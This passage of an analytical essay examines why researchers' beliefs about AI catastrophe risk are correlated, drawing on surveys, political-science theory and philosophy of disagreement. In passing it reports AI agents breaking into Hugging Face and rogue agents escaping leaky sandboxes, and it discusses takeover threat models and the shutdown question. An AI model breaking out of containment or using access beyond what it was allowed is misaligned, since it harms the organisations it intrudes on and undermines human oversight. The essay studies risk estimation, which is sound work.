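If shared evidence explains the correlations, they should be strong only where the evidence overlaps. Someone who expects society to respond badly to early accidents has a reason to assign high probabilities to both step 4 (a trillion dollars of damage) and step 5 (the permanent loss of human power), but no such reason to change her answers to steps 1 and 6. If answers to steps 1 and 6 correlated as strongly as answers to steps 4 and 5, a shared outlook or social influence would be a more likely explanation than shared evidence.

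A survey could also ask researchers how convincing they found the shutdown experiment, then compare those who gave the same answer. If their opinions on goals and off switches were no longer correlated, their views of the experiment could explain the original correlation. That still wouldn't prove that they judged the experiment before the premises.

### People who break the usual pattern

Converse pointed out that real belief systems often combine ideas in ways that surprise outsiders. The Shakers, a religious community, dressed plainly, practised celibacy and withdrew from the wider world. Someone who knew the Amish would have expected them to dislike new technology too, but they prized it and invented a prototype of the washing machine. Converse took such variety as evidence that logic doesn't dictate how ideas combine, though people who know a belief system well tend to feel that each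 part follows from the others.

Some people hold unusual combinations of beliefs about AI. One person who holds such a pair without contradiction shows that the two beliefs are logically compatible. But people also hold contradictory beliefs, so the example is useful only if it's clear how the two fit together.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts current AI methods but supports strong regulation. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that scaling up existing systems had failed to produce AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that predictions of imminent AGI were always badly wrong. Someone who knew only these two opinions might expect him to consider safety rules unnecessary.

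Yet in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus calls for a government agency for AI, as he did before the US Senate in 2023. He also thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban. Later that month he argued that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). In October he warned that AI would lead to deaths, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

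These opinions fit together because Marcus fears unreliable machines. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) quotes him as saying that language models can't really be aligned, since they make things up even when told not to and might likewise ignore an instruction not to harm people. Zuckerman's *Govern or be governed* (2025) describes a talk in which Marcus argued that the systems cope terribly with novel situations where information is scarce. In his essay on the "doomers", Marcus worries that governments are using such systems in war and could cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. The weakness of current systems, which might reassure another researcher, is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation.

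His case shows that someone can doubt current methods and still support regulation. It is weaker evidence about views on AI catastrophe, if that means human extinction or something similar, because an accident in a war could kill a great many people without coming close to that. A survey that measured concern about extinction by support for regulation could misclassify him.

The opposite combination, short timelines with little concern, is also easy to hold consistently. Suppose someone gives Carlsmith's first step a probability of 95% but his third only 2%, because she expects safe systems to be about as easy to build as dangerous ones. With Carlsmith's figures for the other steps, the product is 0.4%.

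A clear public example is harder to find. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects AGI within a couple of years, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks it already exists. Neither man was talking about danger, so these remarks don't show whether he is worried. Huang was also using a modest definition of AGI, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. He could therefore believe that AGI has arrived and still think the systems in Carlsmith's first step are far away.

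In May 2023, superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument for the forecasting company Good Judgment gave median probabilities of 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three steps, all higher than his. The product of these is 42%, twice his figure of 21%. But Carlsmith reports that their medians for the last three steps were 25%, 5% and 40%, and that their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his original 5%. As a group, they thought it more likely than he did that people could build powerful systems and would struggle to make them safe, but much less likely that such systems would permanently take power from humanity.

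A forecaster who expects dangerous systems, but also expects people to stop them in time, can consistently give the first step 80% or more and the whole argument 1% or less. At least half of the forecasters gave the first estimate and at least half gave the second, but they could have been different people, so these medians don't prove that any one forecaster gave both.

Opinions on AI can be closely linked even if there are many exceptions like Marcus. In the imaginary group of 100 researchers, answers on AGI and exaggerated risk correlated at 0.6, but 20 people gave answers that didn't match.

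## What else could bind beliefs about AI risk together?

Logic rules out few combinations of beliefs about AI risk, and a piece of evidence should link only the beliefs it bears on. Converse thought a person's general outlook does more than logic to hold a belief system together, and that social life does more still. Researchers may also share their colleagues' opinions because they chose colleagues who already agreed with them.

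### A general outlook

Converse used "crowning postures" to mean broad views about people and society that someone can use to argue for many narrower opinions. His example was social Darwinism. Someone who believes that society progresses through the survival of the fittest could use that premise to oppose unemployment benefits, free health care and limits on working hours. None of these conclusions strictly follows from the premise, but each can seem to. Likewise, a Shaker could have defended the community's love of machinery by arguing that a washing machine leaves more time for worship.

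AI researchers may differ in how they think about machines that don't exist yet. Steinhardt (2022), in *More Is Different for AI*, contrasted an "Engineering" approach with a "Philosophy" approach. Researchers who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor now but likely to grow. Those who take the Philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use far-fetched thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

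This difference affects several opinions at once. Both sides think an AI system with the wrong objectives is a problem. Engineers cite examples like Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers rely on conceptual arguments and think such systems could threaten humanity's existence. They also disagree about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. An engineer sees an important safety problem, but a philosopher may expect more data to fix it, and worries more about tasks for which people couldn't provide the right data even in principle.

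Steinhardt's impression, which was not based on a survey, was that the typical machine-learning researcher has about 0% sympathy for the Philosophy approach. He started out closer to the engineers and came to think that most of his field underrates philosophy, but he still thinks the philosophers underrate experiments.

Field sees a related divide between respondents who think of AI as a tool and those who think of it as an agent. People with the agent view were less likely to work in engineering roles, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about empirical machine learning. One respondent objected to the assigned reading much as Steinhardt's engineers might: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

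However, the tool and agent views can't explain why Field's respondents bundled their opinions, because he defined the views by those same opinions. A fair test needs a measure of outlook that doesn't mention AI risk. Steinhardt notes the same contrast in law, where an engineer might ask how to regulate self-driving cars and a philosopher might ask whether AI in the courts could undermine liberal democracy. A survey could ask researchers which of these questions deserves more study, or how much they trust thought experiments in other fields. If outlook produces the bundle, opinions on AI risk should not be correlated among people with the same outlook.

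In practice the links would probably shrink but not disappear, because surveys measure outlook imperfectly. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.36 only because each correlates at 0.6 with people's true outlook. If the survey measures outlook with a reliability of 0.6, holding measured outlook fixed will reduce the correlation to 0.18 instead of zero. An analyst might conclude that outlook accounts for half of the link when it accounts for all of it.

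### Occupation and employer

People in the same position in society share interests and information, which Converse considered one of the two social sources of constraint. His example was a movement in the Catholic Church to bring priests closer to the lives of modern workers. He expected the lower clergy to provide most of its support and those higher up to be indifferent or hostile. Two opinions can go together because both suit the same people, who then develop arguments for why one follows from the other.

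For AI researchers, position includes their occupation, employer, funding and training. An engineer at a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to believe that powerful systems will arrive soon and that customers can control them. A safety researcher has a professional interest in believing that customers can't control them. If position explains the bundle, opinions should be more weakly linked among people who do the same job.

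Field doesn't report correlations within occupations, but his averages suggest that the difference between universities and industry explains very little. Industry respondents averaged 0.41 points higher than academics on the statement that AIs will be tools and 0.30 points higher on the statement that risks are overstated. By the formula used earlier for the safety researchers, these gaps would produce a correlation of less than 0.02 in the two groups combined. Industry respondents were also slightly more doubtful than academics that people can always turn AIs off, which would be surprising if they wanted to reassure customers. But only about 14 respondents worked in industry, and that category could include engineers at both leading AI companies and banks.

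In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 of the original signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If commercial interest determined these employees' opinions, we might expect them to play down the danger.

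Critics of the companies argue that alarm also serves the companies' interests. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. The investor Michael Burry dismissed such calls as self-serving. He said a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors, and talk of danger would be useful "hype & puffery" before they sold shares to the public (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal was sincere.

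Burry and Giansiracusa may be right about the motives of particular executives. But if a company benefits from both calm and alarm about AI risk, its interests don't predict what its employees will believe. A more specific prediction would be easier to test, for example that employees who own more shares in a leading company will more strongly favour rules that hold back its rivals.

People's positions also affect what they know. Employees of AI companies can see unreleased systems, so their worry may come from better evidence. To separate the effect of information from that of self-interest, a survey could compare employees of the same company who have and haven't worked with its newest models.

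Two opinions can be more weakly correlated within an occupation because it attracts people who already have similar views on one of them, so a weaker correlation wouldn't prove that the job shaped people's opinions. Suppose the two opinions correlate at 0.5 across the field, and this selection reduces the standard deviation of one opinion to 60% of its field-wide value. The correlation within the occupation will be about 0.33, even if the work never changes anyone's mind.

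### Packages from a few writers

Converse's other social source of constraint is how belief systems spread. Their creators present several ideas together and say that anyone who believes one must believe the others. Keen followers may drop one idea or elaborate on another, but they still agree more about what their outlook implies than they would if each had worked it out alone.

The sociologist John Levi Martin developed a related theory in 2002. He distinguished the tightness of a group's beliefs from its consensus, meaning agreement on the beliefs themselves. He expected tightness to come from cognitive authority, where people accept someone's judgement about a whole domain. Beliefs in that domain can then become connected through "webs of implications". He expected consensus to come from a clear power structure, because people who can't imagine a different way of running their community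 may also be unable to imagine different beliefs.

Martin tested these claims with data on 44 communities. He had studied the same subject in his dissertation on forty American communes (Martin's CV, 2024). AI research is much less close-knit than a commune and has no one in charge, so his theory gives little reason to expect consensus across the field. It does suggest that opinions will be tightly linked if researchers rely on the same few people for their views on timing, goals and control, and more loosely linked if they trust economists on timing and security engineers on control. A survey could test this by asking researchers whom they trust on each question.

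If packages explain the bundle, the links between beliefs should also be stronger among people who have read more of the debate. Reading one side or both could have this effect. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about almost everything to do with AI risk, but someone who reads either of them can learn that belief in dangerous AI goals goes with belief in a high risk of catastrophe.

Among Field's respondents who knew the concept of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew the concept may have picked up both the term and their opinion from the same writers. But the 29% is only about seven people, and the figures don't measure how tightly respondents' beliefs were linked.

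People who read more also understand more arguments, so stronger links among their beliefs could come from good reasoning. A better test is to see what happens when the source of a package of beliefs changes it. In one of Converse's examples, the American temperance movement seemed by the 1960s a natural ally of small-town Republicans. Some eighty years earlier, it had important alliances with the urban left, and its supporters justified those alliances equally well by the doctrine of temperance.

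### Did the 2026 calls to slow down change the package?

Elon Musk signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but many other industry leaders disagreed. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed on the need for a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* similarly notes that the July letter came from people building the systems rather than from outside critics. People building the most advanced AI now publicly support slowing it down more often than they did in 2023.

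Participants in the September debate still disagreed about who should be in control. The table combines those news reports with Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

| | Pace of development | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down | AI companies working together, outside evaluators, a government testing agency |
| Altman | Slow down without stopping | AI companies and outside evaluators now, federal rules when they come |
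| Satya Nadella, head of Microsoft | "Deliberate pacing" | No small group of companies |
| David Sacks, former White House adviser on AI | Companies should slow down if their own models are truly dangerous | No special regulatory treatment for those companies |
| Dave Karpf, critic of technology executives | The commercial race is harmful | Regulators, not the heads of AI companies |

Opinions on open models don't fit into a simple bundle either. Nadella wants both deliberate pacing and a thriving market for open-source AI. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, discusses the July letter alongside a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated banning them.

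Yann LeCun continued to dismiss the danger in an interview after Amodei's essay, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their systems, and called Amodei "deluded", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*.

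All this concerns a few prominent people, and it's unclear whether other researchers changed which opinions they combine. The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. In AI Impacts' survey from December 2024, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differed, so this is weak evidence that support for slowing has grown. Even if it has, researchers' opinions on pace and danger may be no more tightly linked than before.

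The Cybernews results do show that one unexpected combination is fairly common. About 66% of respondents thought that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 52% thought that it requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have held both opinions, although short timelines often go with confidence in current methods. (Some of them may have expected the breakthrough soon.)

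Even with surveys from before and after September, it would be hard to separate the influence of Amodei's essay from that of new evidence that appeared shortly before it. He cited early signs of AI systems improving themselves and an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A researcher who now wants to slow down may be following Amodei, or may have been alarmed by the incident.

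Amodei's other proposals could help distinguish these explanations. He wants exemptions from competition law so that AI companies can coordinate, and the break-in is hardly evidence for or against those exemptions. If researchers who trust him started to support both slower development and the exemptions, they probably adopted both views from him. If researchers who knew about the break-in became more worried whether or not they trust him, and their opinions on competition law stayed the same, evidence would be the better explanation.

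### People who already agree

Safety researchers may agree with one another because only worried people apply for the job. People also leave when they disagree. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A departure like this changes the mix of opinions inside the company and among its outside critics, even if nobody changes their mind.

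Selection can't explain why opinions are linked across the whole field, because moving people between groups doesn't change what they believe. But it can make opinions look linked in a survey that reaches some groups more easily than others. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers whose opinions on timing and control are unrelated. Of these, 250 expect very capable systems soon and think they will be hard to control, and 250 hold each of the other three combinations. A safety fellowship recruits 50 of those who hold both worrying beliefs. A survey then gets answers from 40 of the fellows and a tenth of everyone else.

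| | Hard to control | Easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems soon | 60 | 25 |
| Not soon | 25 | 25 |

The correlation in the survey is (60 × 25 − 25 × 25) / (85 × 50), or 0.21, even though it is zero in the field as a whole. Field's survey could have this problem, because he found most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship.

If selection explains the links between opinions within a community, those links should exist before people join it. Researchers could test this by surveying everyone who applies for a safety fellowship, then again a year later. If the applicants' opinions were already tightly linked, the fellowship didn't create the links. If opinions became more tightly linked only among those who got a place, taking part was probably responsible. Applicants who narrowly missed out would be the best comparison, because they presumably began with similar opinions.

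### Shared evidence or group life?

The strongest argument that the bundle reflects good reasoning starts with the fact that one event, such as an AI system breaking out of a test, can be evidence about several beliefs at once. People can also reasonably change their positions as the technology changes. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Someone could therefore have rejected a pause in 2023 and supported a slowdown in 2026 without changing loyalties. The signatories of the July letter came from rival companies, and many were well placed to see what the newest systems can do.

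Field's results offer some support for this view. Whether AIs deserve moral consideration has little bearing on whether people can control them, and answers about moral consideration barely correlated with answers to the other questions. If researchers were adopting a complete set of opinions from the safety community, they would probably also have adopted the opinion that AIs deserve moral consideration, since the safety researchers mostly agreed with it.

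The best argument that group membership binds these beliefs together starts with people who draw opposite conclusions from the same events. Amodei treated the Hugging Face incident as a warning about advanced AI, while LeCun blamed rogue agents on poor sandboxes. In the same interview, LeCun called effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, "super toxic". Some of its members have worked on AI risk for years. Whether the movement is toxic has no bearing on whether an AI system can escape from a sandbox, so if researchers' opinions on the two questions were correlated, loyalty or hostility to a group would be a likely reason.

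Field notes that the online debate has become tribal, with names like "doomer" and "accelerationist". These labels could come to organise opinions on AI much as liberal and conservative identity does in American politics. Colleagues can also make each other's opinions more consistent by pointing out contradictions, as the researchers did in Coppock and Green's experiment on government spending. Some people in Field's survey expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation but barely knew the standard argument for it. They may have picked up the belief before learning the reasons for it.

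However, two people can reason well from the same evidence and still disagree, and the evidence can even increase their disagreement, as in the example of Maya and Leo. The disagreement between Amodei and LeCun is therefore weak evidence that either of them is following a group.

Current surveys can't settle the question, because each measures people's opinions at a single time. Suppose a survey finds that opinions on timing and control correlate at 0.5 among safety researchers. It could have been 0.5 before they entered the field, or it could have risen from 0.1 after they joined, read the same authors or saw the same experiments. AI Impacts has repeated its survey several times, but comparing the averages from different years doesn't show how individuals' opinions changed.

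To separate the effects of evidence from those of group life, a study would have to ask the same researchers the same questions every year and record when they changed jobs, whose work they read and which experiments they knew about. Even then, the two would be hard to separate completely. Boutyline defines culture as mental content that people share for reasons other than biology, chance or the immediate effect of the same stimulus. By this definition, what several people perceive as they watch the same car crash isn't culture, but the memory they share afterwards is. Similarly, safety researchers may remember the same worrying experiment. It may be good evidence, but they may know about it only because they work together, while colleagues elsewhere have never heard of it.

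## What does bundling imply for the spread of risk estimates and for trust in them?

When researchers' opinions are correlated, their risk estimates end up further apart, whatever the cause of the correlation. Someone who is unusually worried about one crux tends to be unusually worried about the others, so her opinions together raise her estimate instead of partly cancelling out.

### Adding cruxes together

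The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, or 50% to about 67%.

Suppose each researcher's estimate depends on three cruxes: how soon very capable systems will arrive, whether they will have goals of their own, and whether people can switch them off. Each crux moves her log-odds up or down from a shared starting point, and the shifts have a variance of s² across researchers. If s is 0.7, being one standard deviation more worried than average about one crux doubles her odds of catastrophe. If there are n cruxes and every pair correlates at r, then:

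total variance = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three uncorrelated cruxes, the variance is 3 × 0.49, or 1.47. If the cruxes correlate at 0.5, the variance doubles to 2.94. The table assumes normally distributed shifts and a starting point of 50%.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of log-odds | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Researchers on the same side of the average on all three cruxes | 25% | 50% |
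| Estimates between 25% and 75% | 64% | 48% |
| Estimates below 10% or above 90% | 7% | 20% |

Opinions on each crux vary by the same amount in both columns. Extreme estimates become almost three times as common only because more people combine three worrying opinions or three reassuring ones.

Settling one crux also reduces the variance more when the cruxes are correlated. If everyone came to agree on one of the three, the variance would fall by a third when the cruxes are uncorrelated (from 1.47 to 0.98) and by half when they correlate at 0.5 (from 2.94 to 1.47). In the correlated case, it would fall by two thirds, to 0.98, if people also adjusted their other two opinions as far as the correlations predict, but the political experiments suggest that this is unlikely.

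### When does one peak become two?

On a chart of the probabilities, these assumptions produce a single peak at 50% when the variance is 2 or less, and two peaks when it is higher. Any peak or trough lies at a probability p whose log-odds L satisfy:

L = variance × (2p − 1)

Even odds always satisfy this equation, because both sides are zero. Elsewhere, 2p − 1 is smaller in size than L/2, so other solutions can exist only if the variance is more than 2. At a variance of 2.94, the peaks are near 8% and 92%. With three cruxes of this size, any correlation above 0.18 raises the variance above 2, so correlation alone can turn one peak into two.

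The two peaks appear because the probability scale compresses differences in log-odds near 0% and 100%. Raising log-odds from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising them from 3 to 4 takes it only from 95% to 98%, so people with very different log-odds cluster near the ends of the scale. The log-odds still have a single peak in the middle, and estimates near 50% are about four fifths as common as those at the peaks. A chart with two peaks therefore doesn't show that there are two kinds of researcher. It doesn't prove that opinions are bundled either, because five uncorrelated cruxes of the same size have a variance of 2.45, which is enough to produce two peaks.

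The starting point of 50% matters even more. With a variance of 2.94, the distribution of estimates has two peaks only if its median is between about 41% and 59%. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median was 10%. At that median, two peaks would require a variance above about 5.5, but three cruxes of this size produce at most 4.41, when they are perfectly correlated. Bundling would then widen the range of estimates without producing two peaks. The middle 80% of estimates would run from 2% to 34% if the cruxes were uncorrelated, and from 1% to 50% if they correlated at 0.5.

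The calculation also assumes that everyone gives each crux the same weight and draws the same conclusion from it. That assumption fails for a researcher who finds short timelines reassuring because today's systems would then be a better guide to the first dangerous ones. If many people reasoned this way, the same correlations between cruxes would widen the spread of risk estimates less.

### How far apart are the published estimates?

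In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates ran from roughly 0.1% to near certainty.

With a median of 3%, the three uncorrelated cruxes would put 95% of estimates between 0.3% and 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, the range would be 0.1% to 47%, which is much closer to the real spread, although some experts gave estimates well above 47%. Cruxes with larger effects, or more of them, would also widen the range, so the better fit is weak evidence that correlation is the cause.

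After an eight-week debate organised by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median risk estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. The gap is 5.3 in log-odds, or nearly eight doublings of the odds. If the cruxes were uncorrelated, about 0.2% of random pairs of researchers would disagree by at least that much. With a correlation of 0.5 between cruxes, about 3% would. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so such a gap could easily appear in their project even if it is rare in the field.

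A small set of cruxes is unlikely to explain why the superforecasters' answers in the tournament differed by many orders of magnitude. Some of the spread in risk estimates may come from how people handle very small numbers. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Experts may be less sensitive to the format, but two experts with similar beliefs could still report quite different numbers.

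### Joshi's argument against the party line

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), argues that people should be less confident in their opinions if they agree with one camp on many unrelated questions. He starts from nine American political claims, on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes and gun control. In a survey of 406 people by Simon Cullen, support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that the police unfairly target African Americans, though a person can consistently hold either opinion without the other.

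A partisan who is confident in her side's whole list of opinions must think that her side is reliable on all these questions. Because the other side gives the opposite answers, she must also think that it does worse than guessing. Ignorance can't explain that. If physicists and members of the public took a hard physics quiz with two options per question, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, and the public's would be scattered and about half right. Nobody would expect a second cluster of people who got nearly everything wrong.

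Joshi finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything. Both sides may have formed their opinions for reasons that have little to do with the truth, or may have seen a one-sided selection of the evidence. He concludes that partisans on both sides should be less confident, especially if their opinions cluster tightly across many unrelated questions.

He grants that a partisan could answer this challenge by explaining how her opponents came to be wrong about so much at once. Lower intelligence wouldn't explain it, since it should make people's answers random rather than consistently wrong. He thinks the most promising explanation is that the two sides rely on different moral intuitions. Liberals might argue that intuitions about loyalty, authority and sanctity mislead conservatives, and conservatives might reply that liberals miss truths that these intuitions reveal.

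People in the AI debate can offer explanations of the same kind. A worried researcher might say that sceptics take seriously only the problems they can test on today's systems, and a sceptic might say that worried researchers trust thought experiments too much. Either explanation could be right, but the person offering it needs some evidence besides the other camp's disagreement.

### Are opponents worse than chance?

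Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation*, points out an odd consequence of treating opponents as anti-reliable (worse than chance). If both sides agree that the airport car park needs expanding, a partisan who sees her opponents this way should become less confident that it does. Similarly, a researcher who saw AI sceptics this way would have to doubt her own belief that language models make things up whenever a sceptic shared it.

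If a person's opponents do better than chance, their disagreement should lower her confidence at least a little. In Joshi's example, someone who is 60% reliable on a subject disagrees with a person who is 90% reliable. The odds that the more reliable person is right are (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1, so her confidence should fall from 90% to 86%.

This calculation assumes that the two people make their errors independently. If ten people who were each 60% reliable independently disagreed with her, her confidence should fall to about 13.5%. If all ten had copied their answer from one writer who was 60% reliable, it should fall only to 86%. We can therefore learn little from the number of researchers on each side of the AI debate until we know how many reached their opinions independently.

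### Can a cluster be a good sign?

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden uses a simple model to reach the opposite conclusion from Joshi's. Everyone in the model answers a list of unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some people think independently and have a better than even chance of getting each question right, and the rest copy all their answers from a randomly chosen opinion leader. Independent thinkers make different mistakes, so the complete list of answers they give most often is the correct one. Any other cluster of identical answers comes from people who copied the same leader.

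If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, a random person has only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten questions right. But if there are two clusters and someone finds that her answers match the core of one, the probability rises to about 50%. Learning that she belongs to a cluster should therefore make her more confident that she is right about everything. The other cluster doesn't have to tend to be wrong, since its leader also had a 60% chance of being right on each question and happened to make different mistakes.

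However, the model is less reassuring for someone deciding how far to trust a risk estimate. Hedden acknowledges that on any question that divides the two clusters, confidence should fall to about 50% (from 60% in the example) unless there is another reason to prefer one cluster. The danger from AI is such a question. Joshi and Hedden thus disagree about the whole list, but both recommend less confidence in the disputed answers.

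The correct cluster would also be small. Of 1,000 independent thinkers, about six would get all ten questions right, compared with about one who would give any particular set of answers with four mistakes. A survey of 111 people, the size of Field's, would on average include fewer than one person with all ten right. If a large share of a field gave identical answers to ten unrelated questions, copying would be a more likely explanation than independent thought.

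Hedden also describes evidence that could favour one cluster. If a researcher remembers taking her opinions from someone else, in the model that would be decisive evidence that she belongs to a cluster of followers. She can also look at the evidence on the questions themselves, which the model leaves out.

Dellsén argues in *Interthematic Polarization* that reasonable people can come to hold linked opinions on unrelated subjects. Suppose Maya thinks a colleague is wrong about when capable systems will arrive. She can infer that he probably reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence, and either fault makes him a little more likely to be wrong about control too. It is therefore rational for her to trust him less on control, and to put more trust in people who share her view of timing. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) likewise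 suggests that people give more credit to their own side because they infer it is more likely to be right.

Dellsén has two answers to Joshi. First, people who repeatedly rely on misleading sources can be wrong about many subjects without having any strange psychological flaw. Second, trusting one side more doesn't require thinking it is always right, just as it makes sense to rely every day on a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time.

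On his account, people like Maya are not irrational, but outsiders still have a reason to discount her agreement with her camp. If she chose whom to trust on control by their views on timing, her opinion on control partly repeats her opinion on timing. If she was wrong about timing, the mistake will carry over to her opinion on control. A sceptic can follow the same reasoning and end up equally confident of the opposite.

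### A correct theory also links beliefs

A wrong theory can link beliefs as tightly as a good one. The physicists in Joshi's quiz give matching answers because they understand physics. Joshi also describes an engineer who thinks that gravity on the Moon is 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62, and who therefore gets one calculation after another wrong when designing a lunar lander.

Suppose a researcher answers five questions about AI, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the answers are independent, there is an 8% chance that all five are right and a 1% chance that all five are wrong. Now suppose she derives all five from one theory, which has a 60% chance of being true and gives only wrong answers if it is false. The chances become 60% and 40%. She gets three right on average in both cases. Relying on one theory makes her answers either all correct or all wrong, but it doesn't change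 the chance that any one of them is correct.

Joshi accepts that his argument raises no special problem if a single principle underlies all the disputed positions. If there are five separate principles, there is a problem, because someone on one side has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many unrelated questions the camps disagree about.

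On AI risk, that number may be small. Most of the statements that Field found to be linked are about related matters, such as whether AIs have their own drives and whether people can switch them off. A researcher whose opinions on these matters fit together has little reason to worry about Joshi's argument. She has more reason if she also shares her camp's opinions on effective altruism, competition law and the moral status of AIs. The same test applies to a sceptic who thinks that AGI is distant, that off switches will work, that regulation is harmful and that people who warn of catastrophe have bad motives.

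Joshi's argument also requires two clusters of people, and many of Field's respondents didn't belong to either. The argument doesn't apply to someone with mixed opinions, but her opinions aren't necessarily well founded. Joshi imagines, for example, a man called Bill who picks his political opinions by reading tea leaves and ends up with a mixture from both sides.

### How many independent reasons are there?

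People often support a risk estimate by listing several reasons for it. If the same outlook or source lies behind all of them, they are worth less than their number suggests. For n reasons of equal strength that correlate at r, the effective number of independent reasons is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five reasons that correlate at 0.4 count as 5 / 2.6, or about two.

| Number of reasons | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
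|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.4, that is 2.5, however many reasons someone adds.

Suppose Maya starts with an estimate of 10% and has five reasons for concern, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the reasons were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 32 and raise her estimate to 78%. If they count as only 1.9 independent reasons, they multiply the odds by about 3.8, and her estimate should be about 30%.

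Sceptics can also make the mistake of treating related reasons as independent. Suppose Leo has five reasons to expect no catastrophe, any of which would be enough, and he gives each a 50% chance of being wrong. If the reasons are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 3%. If they all depend on the assumption that AI systems will remain tools, that chance could be as high as 50%.

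The formula uses the correlation between a person's errors on different questions, which nobody can measure directly. The correlation across researchers is a reasonable substitute in one respect. Each question has one right answer, so researchers' answers differ only because their errors differ. But a mistake the whole field makes doesn't affect the correlation. If every researcher has overestimated how well safety tests work, for example, their reasons may be less independent than the survey suggests.

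Someone who counts five reasons when the effective number of independent reasons is two will be too confident in the conclusion they support. The low number is not evidence against that conclusion, though, because two independent reasons can be enough if they are strong. Correlations between opinions don't measure how strong the reasons are, so a tightly bundled case for or against catastrophe may still be correct.

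Bundling also affects what we can learn from a researcher's track record. Suppose a researcher correctly predicted when AI systems would reach some ability, and she also warns that they will be hard to control. If both claims follow from the same theory of how AI systems develop, her successful prediction is a reason to take the warning more seriously. It is much weaker evidence for the warning if she merely found both claims in the same essay.
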